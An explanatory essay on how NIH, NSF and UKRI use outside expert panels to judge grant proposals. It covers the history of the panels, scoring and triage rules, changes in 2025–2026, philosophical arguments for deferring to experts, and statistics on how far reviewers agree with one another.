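# Grant peer review: how science funders rely on expert judgment they cannot check, and whether AI reviewers would do better

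## How science funders hand quality judgments to panels of experts

In grant peer review, a research funder asks scientists outside its own staff to judge the proposals it receives. Most large public funders use it in some form. Two of the biggest in the United States are the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency with separate institutes for cancer, ageing, mental health and other areas, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine. Britain's counterpart is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the parent body of the country's research councils. All three receive many more proposals than they can fund. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems could do part of the judging.

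A grant proposal describes work that nobody has done, so a funder can judge only the plan and the applicant's record. Judging the plan takes specialist knowledge, such as whether a strain of mouse suits the question or whether a rival laboratory already tried the same thing and never published the failure. A program officer, the staff member who manages a field's grants, may cover dozens of specialties and have mastered only one or two. Few people have the knowledge needed, and most of them work on the same questions as the applicant. They are old classmates, co-authors and competitors for the same money. A funder that relies on their knowledge is therefore also exposed to their interests, and it cannot easily check their verdicts because its staff lack the same knowledge.

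### How outside review became the rule

Before the Second World War, few funders asked outsiders to judge applications. The historian Melinda Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, describes private bodies such as the Rockefeller Foundation, whose own employees chose whom to fund by judging the scientist, whether or not they understood the science. At the Emergency Association for German Science, which began work in 1920, a small number of eminent scientists weighed applicants' personal qualities as much as their research. NIH used an in-house panel of researchers.

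In September 1945, according to an NIH history, an NIH official named Van Slyke recommended that "study sections" of scientists from outside government take over the scientific evaluation of every research grant application. NIH still uses that name for the panels that score applications, and it still separates their judgment of merit from the later funding decision. After the war, 21 study sections handled about 800 applications a year. By 2023 there were over 250 study sections and nearly 60,000 applications, according to the Washington think tank Brookings (2023).

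NSF used outside referees from its foundation in 1950, which was unusual for a funder, but it treated them as advisers. A division director could fund a proposal with lukewarm reports or turn down one with enthusiastic reports (Baldwin 2013, *The High Quality Research Act*). This did not become a scandal until the 1970s. By then the public was paying for a great deal of science (federal research spending had risen 25-fold between 1948 and 1953), the economy was in trouble, and three legislators attacked particular NSF grants as frivolous. Senator William Proxmire named five that he thought of little value to the taxpayer. Representative Robert Bauman wanted NSF to submit every grant to Congress for approval before promising any money. Representative John Conlan accused NSF's staff of ignoring their own referees and demanded that the agency publish the full reports with the referees' names.

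A House subcommittee held six days of hearings on NSF peer review in the summer of 1975. Physics Today's *Congressmen Conlan and Bauman attack NSF peer review* reported at the time that the congressmen criticised the system's secrecy and effectiveness, while NSF's director, H. Guyford Stever, defended a procedure he thought was working well. NSF agreed to give referees' reports more weight and set up an audit office to check that its staff considered both the favourable and the unfavourable ones. It kept the referees' names confidential, and the idea of congressional approval went no further. NIH had already started its own study of grant review in April 1975, with three public hearings.

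In an interview in The Scholarly Kitchen, *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018), Baldwin argues that scientists met the demand for accountability by insisting that only experts could tell good science from bad. The term "peer review" helped because, unlike "refereeing", it specifies that the referees are fellow specialists. This is one historian's interpretation, but the record fits it well, since both agencies relied more on referees' opinions after 1975 than they had before. From then on, the agencies could use a panel's score both to assess a proposal and to explain to politicians why they had funded it.

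### One application at NIH

Suppose a university laboratory applies for five years of funding to study how nerve cells repair themselves.

Applications submitted through the government's grants website go to the Center for Scientific Review (CSR), the NIH office that runs the panels. Staff there check each one against the formal rules, such as the ban on certain attachments, then assign it to an institute that might fund it and to a study section that covers the subject. An NIH employee, the scientific review officer, recruits the section's members and decides who reads which application, but does not score. *First-Level Peer Review*, an archived applicants' guide from 2017, gives the size of a panel as about 20 members. *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Reed, 2026), a set of slides from March 2026 by CSR's then acting director, reports that full professors fell from 73.5% of appointed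 members in 2019 to 45.5% in 2024, with associate professors making up most of the difference.

At least three members read the application closely and write critiques before the meeting. They also mark it on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1 is the best. University of Arizona guidance for applicants describes 1 as exceptional, 5 as average and 9 as poor. NIH recently simplified the scoring form to three factors. Reviewers use the 1-to-9 scale for the importance of the research and for its rigour and feasibility, and give a yes-or-no mark to the team's expertise and resources. They then give a separate 1-to-9 mark for overall impact. They don't use a formula to set this mark, but NIH instructs them that it can be no better than the mark for importance.

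The agency wanted importance to count for more, because reviewers had long based their decisions mainly on method. In an analysis of more than 123,000 applications from 2010 to 2013 that Reed cites, the score for approach affected the final score more than twice as much as the score for significance did (coefficients of 7.6 and 3.4). In the first round on the new form, the two numbered factors had similar coefficients, 0.47 and 0.54. The two regressions use different scales and outcomes, so only the ratios are worth comparing, and some of the shift follows mechanically from the new cap. Reviewers also may not build the overall score from its parts. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, the pseudonymous NIH reviewer DrugMonkey (2026) argues that hardly anyone does so consistently, and that reviewers instead adjust their scores to signal to staff whether to fund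 an application.

Suppose the three readers of the nerve-repair application give it a 2, a 3 and a 4. Its preliminary average is 3.0, which ranks it ninth among the section's 60 applications this round.

The panel cannot discuss 60 applications in a day, so it triages them, setting aside the weaker-looking ones before discussion. For years it discussed about the top half. Now it votes the applications into thirds and discusses only the top third, about 20 of the 60. The middle third is labeled "competitive but not discussed" and the bottom third "not competitive and not discussed". The nerve-repair application is well within the top third. An application in 24th place would have been discussed under the old rule, but now it goes forward with its three written critiques and no overall score from the panel.

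In the meeting, the three readers present their views and the others ask questions. Then every member without a conflict of interest scores the application, including the many who have only skimmed it or hardly read it. Suppose 6 of 20 members give it a 2, 12 give it a 3 and 2 give it a 4. NIH multiplies the average, 2.8, by ten and records an overall impact score of 28, on a scale from 10 to 90.

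A score of 28 means little by itself, since some panels score more generously than others. For many types of grant, NIH therefore also computes a percentile, which ranks the application against others that the same section has recently reviewed. As with the score, lower is better. If the nerve-repair application ranks 18th among the 180 that the section has reviewed in this round and the previous two, it is at the 10th percentile.

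The percentile mattered so much because institutes normally funded applications down to a certain rank, called the payline. With the same reviewer opinions, the laboratory would get its grant if the payline were at the 12th percentile but not if it were at the 8th. In November 2025 NIH told its institutes to stop building their funding plans on paylines, but one can still infer a rough line from what gets funded. DrugMonkey estimates from NIH's published figures that virtually every application down to the 4th percentile was funded in fiscal year 2025, compared with about the 9th in earlier years, while the overall success rate fell from about 20% to about 13%.

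The panel's output goes to the institute as a summary statement, which contains the critiques and, for discussed applications, the score. NIH's *Information for Reviewers* notes that, by regulation, the agency can award research money only to an application that has passed two levels of peer review. The second level is the institute's advisory council, which includes members of the public as well as scientists. Program officers meanwhile read the statements with the institute's priorities in mind and draft a funding plan, and the institute's leadership makes the final decision. The study section has no legal authority to decide what gets funded, but it has had power because the people who receive its ranking have mostly followed it.

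### What NIH changed in 2025 and 2026

Two events reshaped the first level of review within a year, the first of which was a merger of NIH's review offices. Until 2025 NIH had 24 of them, CSR and one in each of 23 institutes and centres, and CSR handled 77% of applications. On 6 March 2025 NIH announced that CSR would take over all first-level review, and by 1 June it had. NIH expected to save more than $65 million a year, as Axios' *NIH moves to centralize peer review operations for grants and research* reported. Its officials also argued that an institute should not run the panels that judge the work it plans to fund. CSR took on about 30,000 extra applications a year and about 250 staff. Its existing panels could not handle the extra applications, so it is setting up 52 new standing study sections, and many sections have been running at least one overflow panel in every round.

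The federal government shut down for 43 days from 1 October 2025, at the height of a review cycle. NIH cancelled more than 500 meetings and reopened with over 32,000 applications still waiting. In *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*, Reed announced the three-way triage as a way to fit nearly every meeting into one day, which would make reviewers easier to recruit. Summary statements also became shorter. Instead of paragraphs on the discussion, applicants now get a sentence on how far the panel agreed and a few bullet points on what drove the score.

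Reed meant the arrangement to last through the May 2026 round of advisory councils, and in March he still forecast a normal cycle for the autumn. But NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), dated 8 September, kept the 30 to 35% discussion rate for the January 2027 councils as well. NIH now cited the volume of applications instead of the shutdown. More than 35,000 were already under review for that round, before the small-business deadlines, compared with a record 33,640 for the entire May round.

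Reed calls the modifications "highly effective", and they were effective at clearing the backlog. By March CSR had issued 99.6% of the January round's summary statements. He offers no evidence on whether the panels chose as well as before, though CSR plans an evaluation. He also assured applicants that their chances of funding were unaffected. The number of grants does still depend on the budget, but the rule changes which applications can be funded. Under the old line, roughly half of all applications received a panel score, and NIH treated the rest as uncompetitive. Now about a third receive a score and two thirds are formally eligible for funding, so about half of the eligible applications have not been discussed, and staff may fund them on the basis of three critiques alone.

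NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), issued in August, proposes that the agency collect scores as before but show applicants, program officers, institute leaders and councils only a category: "most competitive" for the top 25%, "competitive" for the next 25%, and "not discussed". A companion post, *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026), explains that NIH made the categories large so that nobody could turn them into new paylines. The nerve-repair application, at the 10th percentile, would carry the same label as one at the 24th. The biologists' association AIBS (2026) filed comments against the plan, part of a wider dispute over who should decide. Comments closed on 13 October, and at the start of November DrugMonkey was still describing the change as a proposal.

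### NSF and UKRI

NSF asks outside experts to assess each proposal on two criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts (the good it may do for society), and to rate it from excellent to poor. They may do this individually by post, together on a panel, or both. A panel sorts proposals into broad groups instead of giving each a two-digit score as NIH does. NSF describes the reviews as information for the program officer, who adds his or her own analysis and decides whether to recommend an award, subject to approval by more senior staff. The audit that Stever conceded in 1975 made the reviews harder to ignore, but it left this decision with the program officer.

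NSF also came out of the shutdown with a backlog, and with a much smaller workforce. In a memorandum to staff of 1 December 2025, NSF (2025) cut the minimum number of reviews for a proposal that needs outside review from three to two. One of the two may come from a qualified NSF employee without a conflict of interest, but only in the rare case that the search for outside reviewers fails. The published rule is looser. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), in force since 8 December, introduces the change as allowing one internal review, but the sentence it adds to the guide requires "at least two reviewers, which can be conducted internally by NSF staff". Read literally, this would let NSF staff write both reviews. NSF still lists the notice among the current changes to its guide, so for now the limit of one internal review depends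 on staff following the memorandum.

The same memorandum lets NSF's officers recommend an award without panel discussion if the individual reviews support it. They could already decline a proposal with poor reviews without putting it before the panel, and the agency now strongly encourages them to do so. Panellists can no longer ask for a proposal triaged in either way to come back for discussion. Most panel summaries should be three to five sentences long.

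NSF justified the change by telling staff that its program officers "generally have the technical knowledge and the expertise necessary to make recommendations" without the usual three or more reviews. Many of them are researchers with long experience in their field, so the claim is not absurd. If it is generally true, outside review is a check on staff who could judge proposals themselves, and NSF needs it less for information than for candour and public trust. If it is true only of some officers and some proposals, good decisions depend on officers knowing the limits of their expertise. NSF gave no data on how widely the claim holds. It said outside review would continue, and it made the change under pressure to commit its 2026 budget by the end of September.

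At UKRI, two groups do the work that an NIH study section does in one meeting. Outside specialists first read a proposal separately and score it from 1 to 6, where 6 is the best (at NIH, lower scores are better). The applicant can answer their comments in writing, which NIH applicants cannot do before their panel meets. A separate panel then uses the reviews and answers to rank the proposals against one another, and the research council funds them in that order until the money runs out. Details vary by council.

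The British arrangement gets closer specialists for each proposal than a standing panel of 20 could supply, because the council can look for new reviewers every time. The drawback comes when the panel ranks the proposals. Its members often know a given topic only in general terms, so they too rely on experts whom they cannot fully check. They must also compare a 6 from one reviewer with a 5 from another when the two have never met and each may have read only one of the proposals.

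## The argument for trusting experts one cannot check

When a funder follows its panels' scores, it acts on judgments that its own staff could not have made and cannot verify. The justification for doing so has four premises:

1. The funder's staff cannot tell the better proposals from the worse.
2. Working scientists in the field can.
3. The scores those scientists give convey what they know.
4. They score by the funder's aims and not by their own.

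So the funder should follow the scores.

Defenders of peer review usually argue for the first two. In Northern Public Radio's *Another blow to science in America*, a researcher who has sat on grant panels in several countries writes that other scientists are "the only people qualified" to review complex applications. Even if that is right, the scores could mislead the funder. One reviewer's 3 may reflect the same opinion as another's 2. A reviewer may also score consistently by a standard the funder doesn't share, such as rewarding elegant experiments when the funder wants treatments.

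Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because they concern only the quality of individual proposals and a funder has other aims too. A panel can be right to give an excellent score to the sixth project on the same protein, and the institute may still have good reason to fund something else.

### Why deference can be reasonable

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often rational to rely on judgments one cannot assess, though it may seem careless for an agency to spend public money on them. His principle is that if A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe something, then A has good reasons to believe it too. This holds even if A could not understand B's reasons.

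Hardwig's main example was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done the whole experiment, because it drew on several specialties that take years to learn. Each believed the result partly on the word of colleagues, without being able to check their work. Physicists therefore depend on one another much as the public depends on physicists, and anyone who calls this dependence irrational must say the same of a good deal of modern science. Hardwig concluded that people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves will often hold worse-founded beliefs than people who defer.

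Under this principle, A still needs good reasons to think that B has good reasons for the belief. Hardwig allowed a layperson to ask whether an expert is competent, honest and disinterested, although specialists arguing among themselves would normally dismiss such questions as personal attacks. A program officer is a layperson on many proposals. She can reasonably defer to a panel about nerve repair if she has good reason to think the panel knows the subject and is reporting its view candidly.

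### What a funder can see of its experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what grounds a novice could have for trusting one of two experts who disagree about something she cannot judge. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A funder can observe the first four in part. It could collect track records but rarely does so for individual reviewers.

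A program officer receives reviewers' arguments as written critiques. Goldman doubted that a novice could often judge technical arguments directly, but he thought she might notice indirect signs, such as one expert answering every objection while the other evades them. An officer can catch a reviewer who overlooked the page that answers his complaint. She is less likely to see an exchange of objections and answers, unless she works for a funder such as UKRI, which lets applicants respond to their reviewers.

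Funders can easily see when reviewers agree, but they can also easily give that agreement too much weight. Suppose that half of all proposals are good, and that a reviewer praises 70% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones. After one favourable review, there is a 70% chance that the proposal is good. A second favourable review from an equally accurate reviewer who judged it separately raises the chance to about 84%, and a third to about 93%. But if the second and third reviewers repeat the first, the chance stays at 70%.

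Goldman used a ratio to express how much a second expert's agreement adds to the first's. Given that the first expert has endorsed a claim, the ratio is the probability that the second will endorse it if it is true, divided by the probability that she will endorse it if it is false. When the ratio is 1, her agreement adds nothing. Goldman required only that she would sometimes dissent when the first expert is wrong, not that she be completely independent.

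The average of 20 scores for the nerve-repair application therefore holds much less information than 20 separate readings would. Three members studied it, and most of the other 17 only heard those three describe it. The listeners still add something, because they can notice when a reader cannot answer a question. Reviewers who score separately often disagree about the same proposal, so the officer at least knows that one of them is wrong.

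To see how third parties have appraised a reviewer, a funder can look at credentials such as degrees, posts and earlier grants. These help to exclude people who know nothing of the subject, but they are weaker evidence that a whole field has sound standards, because members of the field awarded them. A funder can see a reviewer's interests when they leave a record, such as a shared employer or a co-authored paper, but attachment to a rival theory usually leaves no record that an outsider would recognise.

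Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A layperson cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but she can see whether it happens at the predicted time. If the astronomer is repeatedly right, she has reason to trust the calculations. Grant reviewers' predictions are harder to check. A project's value may take a decade to appear, and other experts then have to judge it. Most rejected projects never produce the results that would show whether the panel was wrong. Researchers have compared whole panels' scores with later publications, with mixed results, but a program officer choosing between two reviewers seldom knows which has been right more often.

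### How a panel differs from an ordinary agent

Economists have a general model for cases where one party must rely on another whose work it can't fully see. A principal, such as a shareholder, hires an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the job and has his own interests. The principal may choose badly because she can't judge skill in advance (adverse selection). Once hired, the agent may shirk or serve himself (moral hazard). Principals respond by paying for results, monitoring the work or threatening to end the contract.

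The political scientist David Guston applied the principal-agent model to research in *Principal-Agent Theory and the Structure of Science Policy* (1996). Governments want research they cannot do themselves, and they cannot easily tell which scientists can do it or whether the ones they pay have worked carefully. Peer review helps with adverse selection, because the agency asks other scientists which applicants can deliver what they promise. But the agency then has to worry about the review panel as a second agent.

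The usual remedies work poorly on a panel. 27unihted's *The Quiet Attack On Science*, written anonymously by current and former NIH employees, puts the reviewers' honorarium at $200 per meeting day, for work that includes dozens of hours of reading beforehand. It estimates that a drug company might pay a consultant $500 to $1,000 an hour for similar work. The writers oppose NIH's recent changes and withhold their names, so their account needs some caution, but the low pay fits their description of reviewing as volunteer service. A funder cannot do much with payments that small. Scientists review because they learn from it, feel they owe it to colleagues or want it on their record. NIH had offered one useful reward since 2008, a later deadline for standing panel members' own applications, but has now ended it, according to the same account.

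Panel members also often compete with the applicants they judge, a conflict of interest that a client can expect her lawyer not to have. NIH could not exclude every competitor without losing most of the expertise.

The funder also cannot easily inspect the panel's work. Someone who hires a builder knows roughly what a good house is and will find out if the roof leaks. A funder relies on its panel partly to define what good nerve-repair research is, so it may not notice when the panel's standard drifts away from its own. The panel's verdict is also an average of many votes, so no single reviewer has to answer for it. These differences make the premise about the funder's aims hard to check from inside the system. The funder does keep one strong power over the panel, which is to ignore its advice.

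### Whether program officers could choose as well

How much a funder should use that power depends on what its staff know. The premise that staff cannot tell better proposals from worse ones is not literally true, since program officers at NIH and NSF commonly hold doctorates and many have run research projects. NSF also borrows scientists from universities as program officers for a few years. A program officer who has managed a field's grants for a decade may know more than any panel member about what has been tried across the field.

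The argument for delegation still works with a weaker premise, that staff choose less accurately than panels do. NIH staff sometimes pass over an application with a good score and fund one with a worse score. When they do, the applicants' later careers give some indication of whether the panel or the staff judged better.

Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, used the two-step system to compare how well reviewers' recommendations and the discretion of program staff and institute leaders predicted later success in research. They studied applicants to the Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award, an NIH fellowship for scientists who have recently finished their doctorates. Peer review better predicted both the quality of the applicants' later science and their chances of becoming independent researchers.

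The people whom staff chose out of order received a fellowship, and those they passed over did not. If a fellowship helps a career, the comparison should favour the staff's choices. The panels' verdicts still predicted better, which strengthens the finding.

The study is less informative about ordinary research grants. Reviewers of fellowship applications judge a young scientist's promise as well as a project, and they may be better at one than the other. Staff may also have had aims other than picking the most promising scientists. An officer might fund a weaker-scored application because her institute has nothing on a neglected disease, not because she expects the applicant to have a better career. The result is evidence against overriding a panel because staff think they are better judges of scientific promise, but it does not settle whether they should override it to serve the institute's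 priorities. Some agencies outside NIH give program directors wide freedom to choose, arguing that one person will back risky projects that a panel would mark down.

Ginther and Heggeness also warned about regression discontinuity, a common method for measuring what grants achieve. It compares applicants just above a cut-off with those just below it, assuming that the cut-off determines who gets the money. When staff fund applications out of order, the cut-off doesn't fully determine who is funded, and the two groups may differ in ways that staff noticed but researchers cannot see.

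### NIH's move away from scores

NIH has nevertheless been giving its staff more room to depart from the panels' ranking. When it ended paylines in November 2025, NIH (2025) reported that about half of its institutes had been setting them. Even those institutes had sometimes skipped an application inside the payline or funded one outside it. All institutes must now consider the reviews as a whole, along with the spread of topics, the applicant's career stage, the geographic distribution of grants and the investigator's existing NIH funding.

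After a webinar on the policy, NIH (2026) quoted Jon Lorsch, its deputy director for extramural research (the research it funds outside its own laboratories), as arguing that "rather than diminishing peer review, this approach increases its importance". Officials also argued in the webinar that scientists often have their most innovative ideas early in their careers, so funders should look beyond a long publication record.

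Lorsch has a point if staff used to look only at the percentile, because the critiques contain far more information. But a program officer who weighs three technical critiques against one another has to understand them well enough to know which objections are serious. The policy gives more weight to the critiques and less to the panel's ranking, so it works best where staff least need outside experts.

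NIH's proposal of August 2026 goes further. It would replace scores with three categories, hiding the ranking from the people who make the decision. In its notice, NIH says that scores are imprecise, and the working group behind the plan described them as estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability". NIH also says that program officials have "substantial expertise" and would use it more if no single number dominated, and that the change would bring the agency into line with NSF and the Departments of Energy and Agriculture.

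Imprecision is a good reason not to treat the 10th percentile as better than the 12th, but a weaker reason to withhold both figures, since NIH could tell officers how uncertain they are. The comparison with NSF is also loose, because NSF's officers see every reviewer's rating, whereas NIH would calculate a panel average and keep it from its own staff.

Many critics want to keep the numbers. FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, supports categories but wants NIH to report them alongside scores and percentiles. It expects the plan to increase NIH staff's workload and deprive early-career applicants of useful feedback. It has also asked NIH to first publish an analysis of the practical effects and to keep a record of review outcomes that auditors can check. Marcum (2026) points out in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review* that the middle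 label would not separate an application that narrowly missed from one that needs a fundamental redesign. He expects program officers to build their own undocumented "shadow rankings" from the critiques.

That prediction is plausible, because someone still has to decide which of the "most competitive" applications to fund when there isn't enough money for all of them. Officers would still see the assigned reviewers' factor scores, and the easiest way to rank the applications would be to average those scores. If officers did that, they would be using an even cruder number than the one NIH wanted them to stop relying on, because the average would leave out the views of the rest of the panel and any changes of mind during discussion.

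The proposal also fits badly with current practice. Its middle category depends on panels discussing half of all applications, but they now discuss about a third. An application at the 45th percentile therefore goes undiscussed and has no final panel score to place it in the "competitive" band. NIH has said it will publish an analysis of the comments it received and use them in its final recommendation.

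### Political appointees and the last word

The widest dispute is over the role of senior appointees, most of whom are political. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, that requires each agency to name senior appointees to review its discretionary grants, those for which the agency chooses the recipients. The order makes peer reviewers' recommendations advisory and tells appointees to use their own judgment instead of routinely deferring to others. In *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, written for FASEB, Seger (2025) called the order the latest attempt to "subvert" the agencies' peer review.

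On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that oversees federal spending, proposed adding these requirements to the government-wide grant rules. A regulation would be harder for a later president to undo than an order. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) judged that placing peer review below appointees' review would be a significant change at many agencies. The Biophysical Society warned that appointees could in practice veto any science that conflicts with the administration's ideology.

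Supporters defend the rule as a way to make grantmaking more accountable. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) argues in the preamble to its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) that grant spending has grown much faster than oversight of it, and that agencies used awards between 2021 and 2024 to promote a "woke" agenda that most Americans did not share. Its main example from science is a 2024 Senate committee report on NSF. The report sampled more than 3,000 grants and classed over 10% of them, worth more than $2 billion, as questionable projects that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion or a neo-Marxist outlook. By its count, the share of new NSF grants with such a focus rose from 0.29% in 2021 to 27% in 2024. *OMB nominee touts plan to give Trump appointees power to kill grants* (Scholtes, 2026) reports that Hal Duncan, the nominee for deputy director of OMB, promoted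 the plan to senators in June.

OMB's case doesn't depend on appointees being good judges of science. They could accept a panel's verdict on quality and still reject a project because it serves a purpose the government doesn't want to pay for. Elected governments have a legitimate say in which purposes they fund. Proxmire and Bauman made a similar complaint about NSF in the 1970s. OMB is attacking one premise of the argument for delegation, that experts judge by the funder's aims.

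Its evidence, though, supports a complaint about funders' aims rather than reviewers' judgment. OMB writes that officials had designed federal programs and funding opportunities to advance diversity policies. If so, reviewers who gave such proposals high marks were applying the funder's aims. If the Senate report's classification is sound, the rise from under 1% to 27% in three years looks much more like a change in what the agency asked for than a change in thousands of reviewers' preferences. An incoming administration can correct that by rewriting the calls for proposals, without vetoing individual awards after the panels have finished. Such a veto is much harder to distinguish from favouritism.

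Calling peer review advisory is not new, since neither NSF's reviewers nor NIH's study sections have ever had the authority to award a grant. The bigger change is in who may overrule a panel and how they must do it. A program officer who departs from a panel's ranking usually knows some of the science. An appointee who reviews every kind of grant cannot know much of it, but must not routinely defer to the panel, which discourages the habit that Hardwig thought reasonable for someone in that position. An appointee could satisfy this duty by checking each project's purpose and leaving its technical merit to the panel. Much would depend on whether appointees kept to that division, and on whether outsiders could tell if they had not.

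The proposal drew at least 164,000 comments, many of them critical, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) put the number of responses at almost half a million. The counts may differ because of how mass letter campaigns were tallied. Opponents have threatened to sue if OMB adopts the rule.

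Congress has barred OMB from finalising the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026. The ban is in a stopgap spending law that passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. Trump signed the law on 2 September, as Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reported. The ban leaves the 2025 order in place.

Later that month the press reported that the White House was drafting a second order, to create a board that could veto NIH grants that did not fit the administration's priorities. Senators of both parties objected, and the White House dropped the draft within days, though Truthout's opinion piece *Don't Be Fooled* notes that it did not promise to abandon the idea. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reported in October that Susan Collins and Patty Murray, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Appropriations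 Committee, were discussing language to protect NIH's merit-based grantmaking.

Other agencies have begun to write similar rules. More than 100 organisations, including the Association of American Universities, complained to Congress on 5 November that NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules mirroring OMB's, according to Inside Higher Ed. They said NASA and three other departments had also sought to put parts of the OMB text into their grant policies. They argue that these moves contradict the language Congress passed in September.

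As of early December the ban was about to expire. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that OMB had asked Congress for another stopgap, running to 31 March 2027. The campaign *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* warned that none of the pending funding bills would continue the ban. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House Appropriations Committee, has insisted that any final spending agreement block the rule. If the ban lapses before then, OMB will be free to issue the rule, and the dispute will probably move to the courts.

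## How far reviewers agree with one another

A funder has good reason to follow a panel's scores only if they reflect what the reviewers know. It cannot check this directly, but it can check whether other equally qualified scientists would give the same proposal a similar score. Reviewers who agree may all be wrong, but if they disagree widely, many of their scores must be poor guides to whatever the funder wants to know.

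### How researchers measure agreement

Reliability is how closely reviewers agree when they score the same proposals separately. Researchers usually measure it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. The rest comes from differences between reviewers of the same proposal, who may vary in how strictly they mark, whether they like the method or how tired they are. The correlation is 1 if reviewers of the same proposal always give it the same score and some proposals score higher than others, and 0 if two scores for one proposal are no more alike than two drawn at random from all the scores.

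Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, put this in symbols. They write the score that reviewer i gives to proposal j as

Yᵢⱼ = μ + Aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the average score over all proposals, Aⱼ is how far proposal j lies above or below that average, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that one review. If Aⱼ varies between proposals with variance τ², and eᵢⱼ varies with variance σ², the reliability of a single review is

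r = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Under this model, r is also the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal. Aⱼ reflects the average score a very large pool of similar reviewers would give, including any prejudice they share, rather than the proposal's true worth.

Funders rarely rely on one review. Averaging n independent reviews leaves τ² as it was and divides σ² by n, because the reviewers' quirks partly cancel out. Putting σ²/n in place of σ² gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

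reliability of the average of n reviewers = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Recent British data give a realistic value for r. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues obtained the scores for 2,267 proposals to two of UKRI's research councils, one for economic and social research and one for engineering and physical sciences, for *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026). They measured agreement among the councils' outside reviewers as a human baseline for AI systems, and found a mean correlation of 0.24. For three reviewers, the formula gives 3 × 0.24 / (1 + 2 × 0.24), or about 0.49. To reach 0.8, the councils would need about 13 reviewers for each proposal. These results are approximate because the formula assumes an intraclass correlation, and the study reported rank correlations, which compare the order of the scores.

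Suppose 100 proposals compete for 20 grants, and the funder sends every proposal to two separate sets of three reviewers. If the reliability is 0.49 and the scores follow a bell curve, the two sets will agree on about nine of the 20 winners. Two random draws would have about four winners in common. The reviewers do much better than chance, but about half of the winners owe their grants partly to which reviewers they got.

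### Studies that had proposals reviewed again

In 1981, the sociologists Stephen and Jonathan Cole and the statistician Gary Simon published a test of NSF's referees. They took 50 proposals in each of three fields, chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded half of the proposals and rejected the rest. The researchers mailed them to new reviewers, following NSF's own procedure, and the Coles concluded that another equally qualified group would reverse perhaps 25 to 30% of the agency's decisions. Because half of the sample had been funded, tossing a coin would have reversed about 50%, so NSF's decisions were roughly midway between chance and perfect consistency.

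*The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1993) reports that reliability among NSF's original reviewers was 0.25 in chemical dynamics, 0.32 in solid-state physics and 0.37 in economics. Among the new reviewers, who also knew the applicants' names, it was between 0.32 and 0.36. Both groups disagreed to a similar degree, so the cause is unlikely to be how NSF staff picked referees. The figures also help show how much reliability the agency gave up when it cut its minimum number of reviews in December 2025. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25 to 0.37, three reviews have a combined reliability of 0.50 to 0.64, and two have 0.40 to 0.54.

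Researchers can seldom study real NIH reviews because the agency keeps them confidential, so Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison simulated the process in a study published in 2018. They had 43 reviewers score and critique 25 applications for the R01, NIH's standard research grant, and collected 83 overall ratings. They estimated the reliability of a single review at zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14, and found no agreement in the written critiques either. In their view, the result depended more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. NIH had funded all 25 applications, some only after revision, so the reviewers were trying to distinguish among good proposals.

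A larger experiment from the same university used applications that varied more in quality. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analysed the scores that 412 scientists had given to 48 R01 applications. NIH had funded half of these at the first attempt. The rest were early versions that it had rejected but funded after revision. Each scientist read three applications, and each application had about 26 reviewers, far more than NIH would recruit. More than half of the scientists had served on a study section. For overall impact, the researchers estimated that the average score from three reviewers has a reliability of 0.2 and that NIH would need 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Both figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for one review.

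Forscher and colleagues also counted certain kinds of words in the critiques, such as "outstanding", "talented" or "deficient". With three critiques the reliability of this language was practically zero, and they estimated that reaching 0.5 would take at least 86 reviewers. This ought to worry an agency that wants its staff to rely more on the critiques, although a word count is a crude test because two reviewers may raise the same objection to a control group in different words.

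The reviewers in this experiment did not discuss the applications, which may have lowered agreement. But they all reviewed as if they had the main responsibility for the application, which may have made them more careful than some NIH readers.

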